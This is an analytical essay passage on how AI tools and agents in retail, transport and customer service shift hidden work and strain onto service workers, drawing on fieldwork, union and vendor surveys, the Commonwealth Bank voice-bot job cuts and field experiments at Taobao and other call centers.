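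This evidence comes from accident histories and news coverage of events much more serious than a late ride home. No one has shown that service workers lose jobs or pay because they are blamed for software's mistakes. The Shucle study comes closest because it identifies a way this could happen, but Sohn and colleagues do not report how many poor ratings followed a detour.

Blame can also shift from the worker to the machine. When a cashier says the card didn't go through, the machine takes the blame and the cashier's relationship with the shopper survives. Moradi and colleagues cite an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which pairs of people conversed using AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, they held each other less responsible than they otherwise would have, as if the AI had taken some of the blame.

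Comparing the two settings suggests that it matters whether the customer can see the technology. Shoppers can see and hear a self-checkout machine, whereas passengers mainly experience Shucle's software as a driver going the wrong way. By this reasoning, a worker who takes over from an employer's chatbot can blame the chatbot, which the customer has just used, if the employer tolerates such criticism. Dana is worse placed because telling Ms. Hale that the AI assistant muddled the date means criticizing something Ms. Hale chose and pays for. Dana may at least have evidence, since a phone agent can leave a transcript of what it said.

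### What this kind of research can measure

Fieldwork can reveal work that other records miss. A log of the banana purchase would presumably show an ordinary sale. A driver's glance in the mirror isn't recorded, and a driver who handles a passenger well gets no complaint, so good work leaves less evidence than bad work. Researchers can overlook this work too. Kang and Fox had already interviewed administrators, managers and engineers when they realized that the janitors were largely missing from their material, so they set up the workshops. Before the recycling study, Shorey and a student had collected 50 news articles about automation in that industry, and none included a worker's point of view.

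The size of the burden is much harder to estimate. The janitor's "ten more minutes" is the only estimate of one worker's extra time in any of these studies, and it came up in an argument over coffee. Janitors made four rounds in an eight-hour shift, so the robots took up about 2 percent of the shift if the ten minutes applied to all of it, and about 8 percent if they applied to each round. Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), from the same research group, report that the recycling plant ran an average of one extra day a month to make up for time lost to problems with the machines. That is nearly 5 percent of a month with 21 working days. But conveyor belts at a recycling plant jam with or without AI, so the figure may include problems unrelated to it. And if the sorters earned wages for the extra day, the employer bore that part of the cost.

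Choosing what to compare the burden with is even harder. The airport had furloughed all but about ten of its 79 janitors when the pandemic began, and had not fully restored the staff by the time of the study. Those working said they had each taken on two or three extra tasks, partly to cover for missing colleagues and partly because of the robots. This evidence doesn't show how much of the extra work came from each cause. Shucle's drivers had no human-dispatched version of the service to compare theirs with, and a human dispatcher might have caused just as many late arrivals and more arguments.

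All the cashiers had worked at both kinds of checkout in the same store, so they could compare the two, but they disagreed. Moradi and colleagues also cite a survey by Eom and Schneider in which retail workers reported more rudeness from customers in stores with self-checkout than in stores without it. Stores with self-checkout may also differ in other ways, such as being larger or busier.

Who took part in the studies also affects the findings. Only two of the 22 cashiers had left the job, so people who quit because of the machines, or lost hours to them, are mostly missing. Sohn and colleagues recruited drivers partly through on-site managers, who may not have referred the most disgruntled. These gaps would tend to make the burden look smaller than it is. Other features of the research would tend to make it look larger. Researchers who look for hidden labor will generally find some, and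 none of these studies made a comparable search for hidden relief, such as quarrels avoided because a slow customer could take their time at a machine.

Qin and Cheon argue more broadly that workplace studies have described in detail how workers coordinate with one another but have given much less attention to how employers profit from what they do. This is a serious omission for the question of who carries the costs. A reader can learn from these studies that a sorter checks a robot every ten minutes, but not whether the robot earned the plant enough to pay her for it.

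### From checkouts and robots to AI agents

Of these findings, the Shucle one seems most likely to carry over to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on the software being bad. Suppose an airline's chatbot correctly tells a customer that a ticket is nonrefundable, and the customer demands to speak to a person. The person who takes over has no mistake to correct and must repeat the refusal to someone who is now angrier. As agents become more accurate, cases like this could make up a larger share of the conversations that reach staff, even if the total number falls.

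Employers' own agents should also need patchwork. A new sign was enough to throw an airport robot off course, and a restaurant's answering agent would also go wrong if nobody updated it when a private party booked the back room for Thursday. Someone on the staff will probably have to keep it up to date. But a worker who gets a call from an agent can only do compensating patchwork, because the agent belongs to somebody else.

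The physical work and the policing don't carry over to phone agents, which don't spill water or leave without paying for meat. Sohn and colleagues chose ride-pooling partly because everyone shares a vehicle and drivers cannot get away from an unhappy passenger. Phone calls are shorter than bus rides, and the friction in them is probably milder.

Conversational agents also have an advantage over these systems because they can explain themselves, apologize and listen to a complaint for as long as the customer likes. A floor robot cannot tell a janitor why it stopped, and Shucle's software leaves explanations to the driver. Talking to an agent first may leave customers less frustrated when they reach a worker. But ten minutes with a polite machine could equally make them angrier, and none of this fieldwork shows which is more common.

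### The objection that it was always like this

A skeptic could argue that service workers have always absorbed the faults of new technology, and that shops got through it. The history in these studies largely supports that view. In 1916 the first Piggly Wiggly grocery store let shoppers take goods off the shelves themselves, and by 1947 a *Nancy* comic strip had a joke about the accidents customers cause in a self-service store. Barcode scanners, which arrived in the 1970s, spared cashiers from memorizing prices and let managers count how many items each cashier scanned per hour. The worst fears did not come true either. Mateescu and Elish noted in 2019 that the number of cashiers in the United States had grown since self-checkout arrived.

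The burden therefore predates AI, but that doesn't settle who carries it. Wages might have risen long ago to compensate workers for it, but the fieldwork offers little sign of this. Luis did his repairs outside his job description, and the sorters' pay did not change when the robots came, though two cases can't establish what happens to wages in general.

The long history also weakens the more hopeful objection that the trouble will pass once the technology matures. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) points out that designers present patchwork as a transitional stage, while the problems that cause it persist. Stores have had self-checkout since the 1990s, and attendants still have to check the age of customers buying beer. Many machines do improve, though, and nobody knows whether conversational agents will keep needing workers' help, as self-checkout has, or improve as the barcode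 scanner did.

AI agents may differ from self-checkout in how the costs reach the people who could reduce them. Target, Walmart and Dollar General have all cut back on self-checkout in recent years, and retailers often cited losses and theft. They owned the machines, bore the losses themselves, and could remove the machines. The strain on attendants does not seem to have influenced the decision, but the cutbacks gave attendants some relief anyway. By contrast, when other people's phone agents lose a restaurant money, the company that could fix the agents does not bear the loss.

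## What call-center workers report

Call centers already use chatbots and voice bots to deal with customers first. Many also give their staff an AI assistant that listens to calls and offers a transcript, a suggested reply or a partly completed form. Unions, academics and software companies have all asked these workers about AI. The work was tiring long before AI arrived, so older research helps to interpret their answers.

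Taylor and Bain's *‘An assembly line in the head’* (1999) examines the rapid growth of British call centers in the 1990s, partly through two surveys in Scotland in 1997. The title refers to a worker who knows, while finishing one call, that the next is already waiting. The phone system sets the pace, as a conveyor belt does in a factory, and it can also record every call. For *Working the Phones* (2017), Woodcock took a job at a British sales call center. Supervisors there couldn't listen to every recording, but they could retrieve any of them, and workers feared that one bad conversation would cost them their monthly bonus.

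Call centers vary, and Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues, in *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres*, argued against treating them as all alike. An international comparison that Woodcock cites rated call-center jobs by how much discretion workers had and how often managers monitored them. By that measure, 67 percent of workers had low-quality or very low-quality jobs, and 12 percent had high-quality ones.

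Workers cope with abusive customers partly by turning to each other. *Communities of Coping* (Korczynski, 2003) drew on research in four call centers in Australia and the United States and treated customers as a source of both pleasure and pain. A worker who has just been shouted at might take off the headset and tell the person at the next desk about it. Korczynski called the informal groups workers form in this way communities of coping, and considered them part of what Hochschild had called collective emotional labor. In *Coping Strategies in Call Centres*, a study of 480 workers, heavy demands led to less emotional exhaustion when colleagues and team leaders tolerated absences, which, like talking to a coworker, take time away from the phone.

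### Fifty fewer easy calls

Suppose 100 customers phone a bank. Sixty have easy questions, such as when a branch closes, and each call takes three minutes. Forty have hard problems, such as a payment that went to a stranger, and each call takes ten minutes. The bank then installs a voice bot that resolves 50 of the easy calls, leaving workers with ten easy calls and all 40 hard ones.

| | Before the bot | With the bot |
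|---|---|---|
| Calls that reach workers | 100 | 50 |
| Share of those calls that are hard | 40% | 80% |
| Total minutes of work | 580 | 430 |
| Average length of a call | 5.8 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Hard calls in eight hours on the phone | 33 | 45 |

The bot has cut the total work by 150 minutes, about a quarter, without creating any hard calls. But a worker who spends eight hours on the phone now gets 12 more hard calls than before.

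Easy calls also gave workers a rest. Assuming calls arrive in random order, workers used to get fewer than two hard calls in a row, on average, before an easy one. They now get an average of five, which take about 50 minutes, and have fewer chances to talk to the person at the next desk.

Targets set for the old mix of calls make this worse. If the bank still expects an average of 5.8 minutes per call, a worker has to finish each hard call in six and a half minutes. Pay can fall too, as it can under piece rates. Workers who get a bonus for taking 80 calls in eight hours used to take about 83, but now they take about 56 and miss the bonus.

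A manager could recalculate the targets in an afternoon. How the bank uses the 150 minutes matters more. If it keeps all its staff and gives them longer gaps between calls, they may well be better off than before the bot. If it cuts staff by a quarter, the remaining workers are as busy as ever and spend nearly all their time on hard calls. If it cuts staff by half because the number of calls has halved, it has 290 minutes of labor for 430 minutes of work, and customers also wait longer.

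Some workers may prefer the new mix, because answering the same question 60 times is dull and solving a problem can be satisfying if they have the training and authority to do it. In CCW's *Tech vs. Humanity* (2025), an industry study, only 13 percent of call-center leaders believed their current staff were equipped for complex work. A company that sells AI to call centers distributes the study, but these leaders have little reason to exaggerate how poorly they have prepared their staff.

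### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of which it planned to replace with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, a claim the union disputed, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The bank later had to reverse its decision.

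Members of the Finance Sector Union who worked on the phones told the union that calls were increasing. They described managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union said the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts.

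The bank and the union explained the reversal differently. A bank spokesperson told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*) that the first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the bank had apologized to the employees. The statement didn't mention the bot or the number of calls. According to the union, management admitted failing to consider that calls would keep increasing for several months.

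Both sides could have been right about the calls. A bot could take 2,000 calls a week and still leave staff busier if the line was getting 3,000 more. The bank's figure also looks too small to justify the cuts. At a generous ten minutes each, 2,000 calls come to about 333 hours a week, or nine full-time jobs. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or the 45 people may have had other duties, but neither side's account explains the gap.

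The bank bore part of the cost of the extra calls by paying overtime. Because of the mistake, the 45 employees, some of whom had worked there for decades, spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs. The bank apologized and let them choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving with a payout. These employees were fewer than 2 percent of the bank's 2,400 contact-center staff. A union and a tribunal helped them get the decision reversed, which is help that the host of a small restaurant probably wouldn't have.

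Another of the bank's employees, Kathryn Sullivan, unknowingly helped train the chatbot that led to her losing her job, according to the Finance Sector Union's *AI use doubles but protections remain woefully inadequate*. The bank has continued to automate, and iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that the bank plans to make wider use of an AI agent that directs customers to support.

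### Correcting the assistant

AI assistants affect workers differently because the worker stays on the call throughout. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues spent a week at a power company's call center in China and interviewed 13 of its workers. The assistant transcribed calls with about a second's delay, labeled the customer's mood and filled in the workers' form for each call.

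Workers liked the transcript. One worker, who sometimes forgot an address a customer had just given, scrolled up to find it and said of the transcript, "I really can't do without it." When the same worker's headset broke and the worker could speak to the customer but not hear them, the worker continued the call by reading the customer's words on the screen.

Workers most needed the transcript during calls with angry customers, which could last more than half an hour, but it sometimes stopped after 10 or 15 minutes. It also often failed with strong accents and with Cantonese, and it split phone numbers into pieces that workers had to retype. The mood labels seemed to depend on how loudly people spoke, so most workers ignored them.

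The forms needed the most correction. The assistant suggested an address and then chose the power supply unit that served it, so a mistake in the address could send the job to the wrong place. Its summaries were also wordy, but the company wanted short entries in its standard terms. One team leader said that typing the entry himself might have been faster than trimming the template.

Qin and colleagues group these problems into learning, compliance and psychological burdens. The compliance burden is mostly verification and error correction. Participants were positive about the assistant overall. Qin and colleagues leave open whether it raised or lowered the psychological burden.

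The study covered only 13 workers at a single site. Six of them had been in the job for four months or less, so they had little experience to compare with. The first author works for the power company, although outside researchers collected and analyzed the interviews to limit bias.

*The Agent and AI Disconnect* (2026) is a larger American survey by UJET, which sells call-center software. It covered 250 workers at companies with 500 to 5,000 employees, and 93 percent felt they had to double-check information from AI before using it with a customer. But 69 percent said AI reduced their work after calls, such as writing notes, and all said it saved time.

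Two-thirds of the workers said they used the time AI saved to handle more customers. Another 20 percent used it for work such as selling or solving complex problems, and only 14 percent used it to reduce stress and pressure. If those answers are accurate, employers received most of the saved time as extra output, though 24 percent of workers said the time savings had helped them earn more money. UJET also reports that 78 percent had earned promotions this way, a share so high that respondents may have misunderstood the question.

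In UJET's report, 14 percent of workers said that customers were more emotional after a bot had failed to help them, and 13 percent reported more stress and burnout as a result. These figures are milder than the report's description of workers who have to deal with the problems failed bots leave behind. UJET also writes that 65 percent of customers complain on most or all calls about repeating what they have already told a bot. It didn't survey any customers, so this is presumably the share of workers who hear such complaints that often.

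### Tools that help and tools that watch

In 2023, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-center members with Cornell and McMaster universities. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, a summary for US senators, the union's secretary-treasurer, Ameenah Salaam, writes that most respondents said automated feedback tools worsened their stress. Some of these tools judge a worker's tone of voice and speaking pace during a call. Similar shares said the tools didn't make the work fairer, easier or more interesting. But Salaam also reports that tools that helped workers find information about products and customers, or that helped with training, had a positive effect on job satisfaction. She doesn't give percentages.

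Some members also told the union that the feedback tools suggested wrong solutions and that workers could face discipline for following advice that broke company policy. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's mistake.

Employers may end up paying for some of the stress, because they have to cover for absent workers and replace those who leave. *Making call center jobs better*, an earlier survey by Doellgast and O'Brady, found that workers with very high stress were absent 10 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for those with low stress. Among the very highly stressed, 44 percent were planning to look for another job, compared with 8 percent of those with low stress. However, the causation may run in both directions, because someone who already wants to leave may find the same job more stressful.

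In Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, two groups of workers sometimes thought the AI's recommendations were wrong, and those who were free to overrule them felt more in control of the service they gave. Some employers used AI feedback only for coaching, so workers could adopt the suggestions that made sense. Others included it in performance reviews, where the context of a call was often lost. For *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecommunications call-center workers in Britain and Greece. These workers tended to attribute their worries about new technology more to managers and business models than to the technology itself.

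The workers who welcome AI mostly describe tools that leave them in charge. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that 64 percent of surveyed customer-service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba agreed that the assistant's suggestions were good, 29 percent were neutral and 7 percent disagreed. The power company's workers valued not having to remember addresses, and many of UJET's respondents were glad to have fewer notes to write. A transcript or a suggested reply can help on a hard call, and the worker can ignore it when it is wrong.

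### Who asks and who answers

Several union surveys have asked finance workers about AI, although many of these workers aren't in call centers. The Finance Sector Union's *AI in the finance sector* (2025) reports on a late-2024 survey of 2,200 Australian workers, more than three-quarters of whom hadn't discussed AI with their employer. Financial Newswire's *Women, older staff lag in AI adoption, survey shows* covers the union's next survey, of more than 1,000 workers. In that survey, 70 percent said that AI threatened their job security, up from 60 percent a year earlier, and the figure at the Commonwealth Bank was 81 percent. In Ireland, the research group Tasc surveyed about 600 workers for another union. The Irish Times reported in *Most financial sector workers believe AI will lead to job losses* (2025) that most of them expected AI to bring job losses and worse pay and conditions, though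 many also saw potential benefits.

These numbers measure fear, which harms the people who feel it, but they don't show how many jobs will be lost. Australia's Finance Sector Union has since interviewed its members in more depth for *No longer a hypothetical*, a report it introduces in *AI in finance*. Workers said that AI gave customers false information, which created extra work to fix the errors and left front-line staff to face the frustration, according to a union release that the Communist Party of Australia reprinted as *Finance workers* (2026). In the example of the 100 calls, 15 wrong answers from the bot would use up all 150 minutes it had saved if each led to a ten-minute call to a worker. The release doesn't give the error rate, and it reports that most of the workers saw benefits in AI.

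Unions have a stake in survey results because they use them in bargaining. The CWA recruited telecommunications workers for one survey by Doellgast and O'Brady with a notice headed *Activist Alert! Help Fight AI*. Workers who like the new tools would be less likely to respond to that notice. In May 2026, the local branch CWA 1104 (2026) was asking members to take another survey hosted by Cornell, telling them their answers would help the union fight for their priorities. The academics' involvement may improve the questions, but it can't supply the views of workers who didn't respond.

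UJET, a software company, has less obvious interests. It sells replacements for workers' current AI tools, so it has a reason to publicize that 93 percent of workers could do their jobs without them. It also recommends moving to cloud-based software with closely integrated tools, which is what it sells. Unions and UJET therefore both benefit when workers are unhappy with the AI they have. Employers may benefit when workers say they are happy with it, and workers may say this if they suspect that a manager will see their responses.

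Workers are the best source on whether a call upset them or whether they feel watched. Even in a neutral survey, though, they are less reliable on how many minutes a tool saves, so field experiments measure speed and customer ratings directly. Workers also can't know how many people their employer would have hired without the bot.

Workers also get a skewed view of a bot because customers whose questions it settles don't reach them. They hear only from those it failed or never helped, so they may think it is much worse than it is. A manager can see from the call figures that 50 calls no longer reach the staff, but learns little from them about what it is like to take the 40 hard ones.

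## Field experiments in customer service

A call-center worker knows how tiring the hard calls are, but not what the same week would have been like without the bot. A field experiment can supply that comparison. A company gives a new tool to randomly chosen workers, while the rest carry on as before. Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, any large difference that appears later is probably due to the tool.

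The evidence comes mostly from company logs, which record how long a conversation lasted, what rating the customer gave and whether the customer came back with the same problem. These are reasonable measures of what employers and customers get from AI, but poor measures of the strain on workers, because six minutes of abuse and six minutes of pleasant conversation look much the same in a log. Only one of the experiments below included daily surveys of how workers felt.

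### Supervising an AI agent on Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies workers who had to step in when an AI agent failed. The study took place at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, where about 38,000 remote gig workers answer customers by text chat. In an experiment from August 15 to 31, 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to keep handling every chat themselves as a control group. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment.

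The agent could take only standardized questions, which made up 5.8 percent of the chats. Nearly three-quarters of the chats it finished alone were about payments. The supervising worker could follow each of the agent's chats on a separate screen while chatting with other customers. Two algorithms also monitored the agent's chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond the agent's abilities. Either algorithm could hand a chat to the worker, who could also take over at any time.

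On the chats the agent could take, average length fell by about 15.5 percent. (Wang and colleagues give the figure as 16.8 percent, but that is the raw coefficient from a model of the logarithm of chat length. The gap between the coefficient and the actual percentage change is wider for larger effects, so the changes in length below are also converted.) Customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within seven days with the same issue did not clearly change in the main analysis, but it rose by 2.5 percentage points when Wang and colleagues analyzed the data by hour instead of by day.

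The supervising workers also did slightly better on the other 94.2 percent of their chats, which they handled from start to finish. Ratings on those chats rose by 0.091 points and their length fell by 1.8 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention. With the agent doing some of the typing, workers switched to other conversations less often and spent about six seconds less away from each chat, out of an average of 213. The rise in ratings was small, but it applied to 16 times as many chats as the fall did, and the two roughly canceled out. Across all chats, length fell by about 3 percent, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed measurably.

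### Four ways a chat could go

The average does not show the large differences between the chats that workers had to rescue and the ones they could leave alone. Wang and colleagues sorted the agent's chats into four groups by outcome and compared each group with similar chats that control workers had handled alone.

| Outcome | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Customer returned with the same issue | Rating (out of 5) |
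|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: an algorithm detected a request the agent couldn't handle | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: an algorithm detected frustration or distrust | 8.6% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Early takeover: the worker stepped in before any alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation: the agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

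By the paper's own figures, length was 19.1, 40.8 and 9.5 percent greater for the three kinds of takeover, and 64.6 percent lower when the agent finished alone.

Technical escalations took longer, but workers corrected the errors successfully, and customers ended up about as satisfied as if a person had answered from the start. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. They took 50% longer, more customers contacted support again, and ratings dropped by almost a full point. Early takeovers added the least time of the three, and slightly fewer customers may have contacted support again, but ratings still fell by about half a point.

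To find similar chats, Wang and colleagues used twelve characteristics of the customer, the worker and the conversation. These included the type of problem, the worker's past ratings, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, as scored by a language model. A statistical model combined the characteristics into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a chat with those characteristics would belong to the supervised group. Of the 11,507 chats the agent had started, they paired 11,069, each with the control worker's chat that had the closest score.

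Most of the anger seems to have built up during the conversation. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe negative emotion), the first messages of customers whose chats ended in an emotional escalation scored about 1.7, much like everyone else's. The alert also tended to come late in the chat, whereas technical escalations and early takeovers happened sooner.

But a customer's first message doesn't show whether they will lose patience. Some customers would have become angry with a human worker too, because they didn't like the answer. The emotional escalations include only chats that had already gone wrong, whereas the matched chats include many that went well, so the agent probably caused less than the whole 0.93-point drop. The bias is reversed for chats without an escalation, because none of them went badly enough for a person to take over. Customers still rated these chats 0.86 points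 lower than similar chats with a person, although their problems came back no more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's communication style lowered the ratings.

When each outcome is weighted by its share, the chats the agent finished alone account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. So most of the loss in quality fell on customers in chats that no worker joined, while the workers who supervised those chats saved time.

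### What a rescued chat pays

Taobao pays its workers by the chat. For chats the agent couldn't take, Alibaba multiplied the fee by a quality bonus. For chats the agent could take, Alibaba paid by volume, and the worker earned the same fee whether the agent or the worker finished the chat.

Suppose the fee is $1 a chat and a control worker needs eight minutes for such a chat, earning 12.5 cents a minute. An emotional escalation lasts 12 minutes and pays 8.3 cents a minute, about a third less. Across all the chats the agent started, the average falls to 6.8 minutes, so a worker who gets a typical mix of them earns 14.8 cents a minute, 18 percent more than the control worker. (With the paper's unconverted figures, pay per minute would fall 29 percent for an escalation and rise 20 percent for the typical mix.)

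These bounds are rough because workers handled about three chats at once. A 12-minute chat may take only four minutes of a worker's attention, and a worker who waits an extra minute for one customer can use it to help another.

The length of a chat also includes the time the customer spent with the agent. After an emotional escalation, the worker sent an average of 8.9 messages, whereas the average chat in the whole experiment contained 13.8, so the worker earned the fee with about a third fewer messages. This count leaves out the time the worker spent watching the agent or reading what it had already said, and the average chat may have been harder than the standardized ones the agent took. Still, pay per message could well have risen while pay per minute fell. Whether the worker was better off depends on how much harder it is to write nine messages to an angry person than 14 to a calm one,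 which the logs don't measure.

Emotional escalations were also rare. The 302 workers had 972 over 17 days, or about one each every five days. If the agent had taken half of all chats and failed in this way at the same rate, each worker would have had more than one a day.

The experiment probably raised workers' hourly earnings slightly, though Wang and colleagues didn't report earnings. Workers had as many chats open at once as before, and each chat was about 3 percent shorter, so they could finish about 3 percent more chats per hour as long as customers kept arriving. Better ratings on the chats they handled alone may also have improved their bonus. The gain depends on the fee per chat staying the same, and Alibaba could lower it once it knows that supervised chats take less work.

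### Why workers did less for angry customers

Workers put in less effort after an emotional escalation than after the other two kinds. They sent about 11 percent fewer messages than after a technical escalation. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to grade what the workers wrote. It classified 44 percent of workers as proactive after an emotional escalation, compared with 57 or 58 percent after the other two. Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions after an emotional escalation, but their empathy was about the same in all three groups.

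Wang and colleagues interpret this as learned helplessness, a term from the psychologists Maier and Seligman. People who repeatedly find that nothing they do makes a difference tend to stop trying. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Lu explains that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad customer experience around.

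The pay rule suggests a less clinical explanation, that workers were rationing effort they weren't paid for. A worker with three chats open has to decide which customer gets the next minute. According to Wang and colleagues, a better rating earned nothing extra on a chat the agent had started, but could raise the bonus on one of the others. Spending that minute on the calmer customer would be sensible, and would fit the higher ratings on chats that workers handled from start to finish.

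Pay can't be the whole explanation, because workers put more effort into technical escalations for the same flat fee. The chance of success must matter too, but that is consistent both with workers having given up and with their choosing where to put their effort. A company could test which is true by paying a bonus for rescuing angry customers. Workers who are rationing their effort should try harder, while those who believe nothing will help would probably respond less. The answer affects who can fix the problem, since an employer can change a fee more easily than it can change what workers believe.

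Part of the apparent shortfall in workers' effort after emotional escalations may be due to timing. These escalations came after the customer and the agent had exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages, compared with about three for technical escalations. By then the customer had probably given the order number and described the problem, so the worker had fewer questions left to ask. Wang and colleagues also count the worker's smaller share of the conversation as a sign of disengagement, but a late takeover shrinks that share regardless of effort. The differences between emotional and technical escalations in the number of rounds and the speed of replies could be due to chance.

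All three groups scored about 1.7 for empathy on a scale from 1 for a mechanical reply to 3 for a reply that fit the customer's situation, with stock phrases in the middle. But a transcript shows little about emotional labor. A worker can send "I'm deeply sorry" in a second or two, and the words look the same whether the worker means them or is worn out from saying them.

### One team for the angry customers, or everyone

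Wang and colleagues discuss two ways to organize this work. A company could have a specialized team supervise the agent, which might catch trouble sooner, or it could mix supervision with ordinary chats, as Taobao did.

The choice would change who carries the strain. The 972 emotional escalations came to about 57 a day, and the average worker in the experiment handled 34 chats a day, counting days off, so a team that only rescued angry customers would have needed about two people. Those two would have spent all their time on such chats, which in the experiment were spread across 302 workers who each got about one every five days. "You have to think about the wellbeing and morale of these workers," Lu told Tuck, and she suggested extra training, incentives and recognition for them.

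The mixed arrangement spreads out the strain on workers and gives them easier chats in between. It can hurt customers, though, because a worker busy with other customers may notice trouble in the agent's chat too late. Early takeovers did much less harm than emotional escalations, but workers chose which chats to take over early and may have picked the ones they thought they could save.

### When the worker decides what to send

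Most field experiments in customer service have tested AI assistants for workers. The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed workers who provided technical support to businesses as their employer introduced an assistant based on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the study compared workers who had it with workers still waiting for it. This is weaker evidence than random assignment if managers had reasons for letting some people go first.

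Workers with the AI assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers solved up to 30 percent more, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved changed little on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the assistant was spreading the best workers' habits to others. They also reported that customers were politer to workers who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often. Employers' logs rarely contain a closer measure of relief from emotional labor.

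It is less clear who gained from the extra output. A worker who used to solve 20 problems in a shift would now solve 23. If the worker earns a fixed hourly wage, the employer gets three more solutions for the same pay, and the worker deals with about three more customers. The worker may still have an easier day if 23 polite customers are less tiring than 20 impatient ones.

Alibaba tested an assistant too, seven months before its experiment with the AI agent. *Generative AI in Action* reports that the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 new workers a tool that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. Access to the tool made chats 1.1 percent shorter and raised ratings by 0.042 points, but did not change how often customers returned with the same problem. The effects are small partly because workers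 used a suggestion in only about one chat in five. Nearly 18 percent of those with access never used one.

The assistant didn't reduce the time workers spent typing, but it saved customers some effort. Customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures because they more often only had to confirm what the worker had already worked out. In Alibaba's anonymous survey of the workers five months later, about two-thirds of both the highest- and lowest-ranked workers agreed that the suggestions made their work easier, and about one in ten disagreed. Workers were most likely to follow the suggestions when they were busy.

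*Generative AI in Action* also reports that the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers who had started with the lowest ratings, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth who had started with the highest. The top workers replied more slowly late in the chat and spent more time in other conversations, which suggests that the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well.

Some of this pattern may be due to chance. A new worker who had a run of unhappy customers in the first month would probably have better luck in the second, with or without AI, and one who had a lucky first month would tend to slip back. The average rating of the weakest workers with access rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. That is almost exactly the study's estimate of the tool's effect, which would leave no room for an ordinary rebound. The average gain across all workers doesn't have this problem.

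### Using a tool and cleaning up after one

The two Alibaba experiments took place on the same platform in the same year but had opposite effects on ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings slightly, while the AI agent lowered them by 0.412 points on the chats it could take. The comparison is loose because the assistant went to new workers who dealt with returns and refunds, whereas the agent mostly answered questions about payments and promotions.

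Even so, the difference makes sense, because a worker with an assistant can catch mistakes before the customer sees them. Taobao's workers needed only about seven seconds to decide what to do with a suggestion, and a bad one did no harm if they rejected it. But they weren't especially good at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The weakest workers used the assistant in 40 percent of chats where its suggestion matched the kind of problem they later recorded, and in 37 percent of chats where it didn't. The strongest workers used it in 20 and 16 percent.

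When an AI agent makes a mistake, the customer sees it first. The worker then has to find out what the agent said and calm the customer before starting on the original problem. An AI assistant, by contrast, gives its suggestions to the worker instead of dealing with the customer directly.

A separate experiment suggests that customers may not believe a person has taken over. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) studied 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers with an AI assistant replied 22 percent faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy. But when a chatbot had already failed the customer, a very fast reply made the customer suspect another bot, while slower replies helped restore trust. The worker then bears some of the burden of the bot's failure,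 and the assistant's main benefit, speed, adds to it.

The assistant also helped little with repeat complaints, such as deliveries that kept going wrong. Workers answered faster, but customers were hardly any happier because nothing a worker wrote could fix the deliveries.

Similar problems may arise on phone calls. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier field study of a call center, *Voice-Based AI in Call Center Customer Service* (2023), in which a voice system reduced complaints in some cases. But when the system failed to recognize callers' speech, more of them asked for a person.

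### How workers felt

Zhang and Narayandas also measured workers' moods directly in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025), a study of an American prepared-meal delivery company whose workers answer customers by chat, email and phone. Between January and September 2021, the company gave its chat workers an AI assistant on randomly chosen dates. At the end of each day, workers rated how they felt on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

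Workers who only did chat became happier once they had the AI assistant, and those with less experience gained more. Without AI, the average worker needed more than a year in the job to feel as happy as a new worker who had it.

Workers who also answered phones or emails became less happy overall. On chat days, the assistant helped them much as it helped everyone else, but on days when they worked without it, they felt worse than colleagues who had never used it. The company had bought the assistant for chat, and phone work had not changed, but Zhang and Narayandas think the assistant had raised these workers' expectations, so that ordinary calls and emails now seemed harder.

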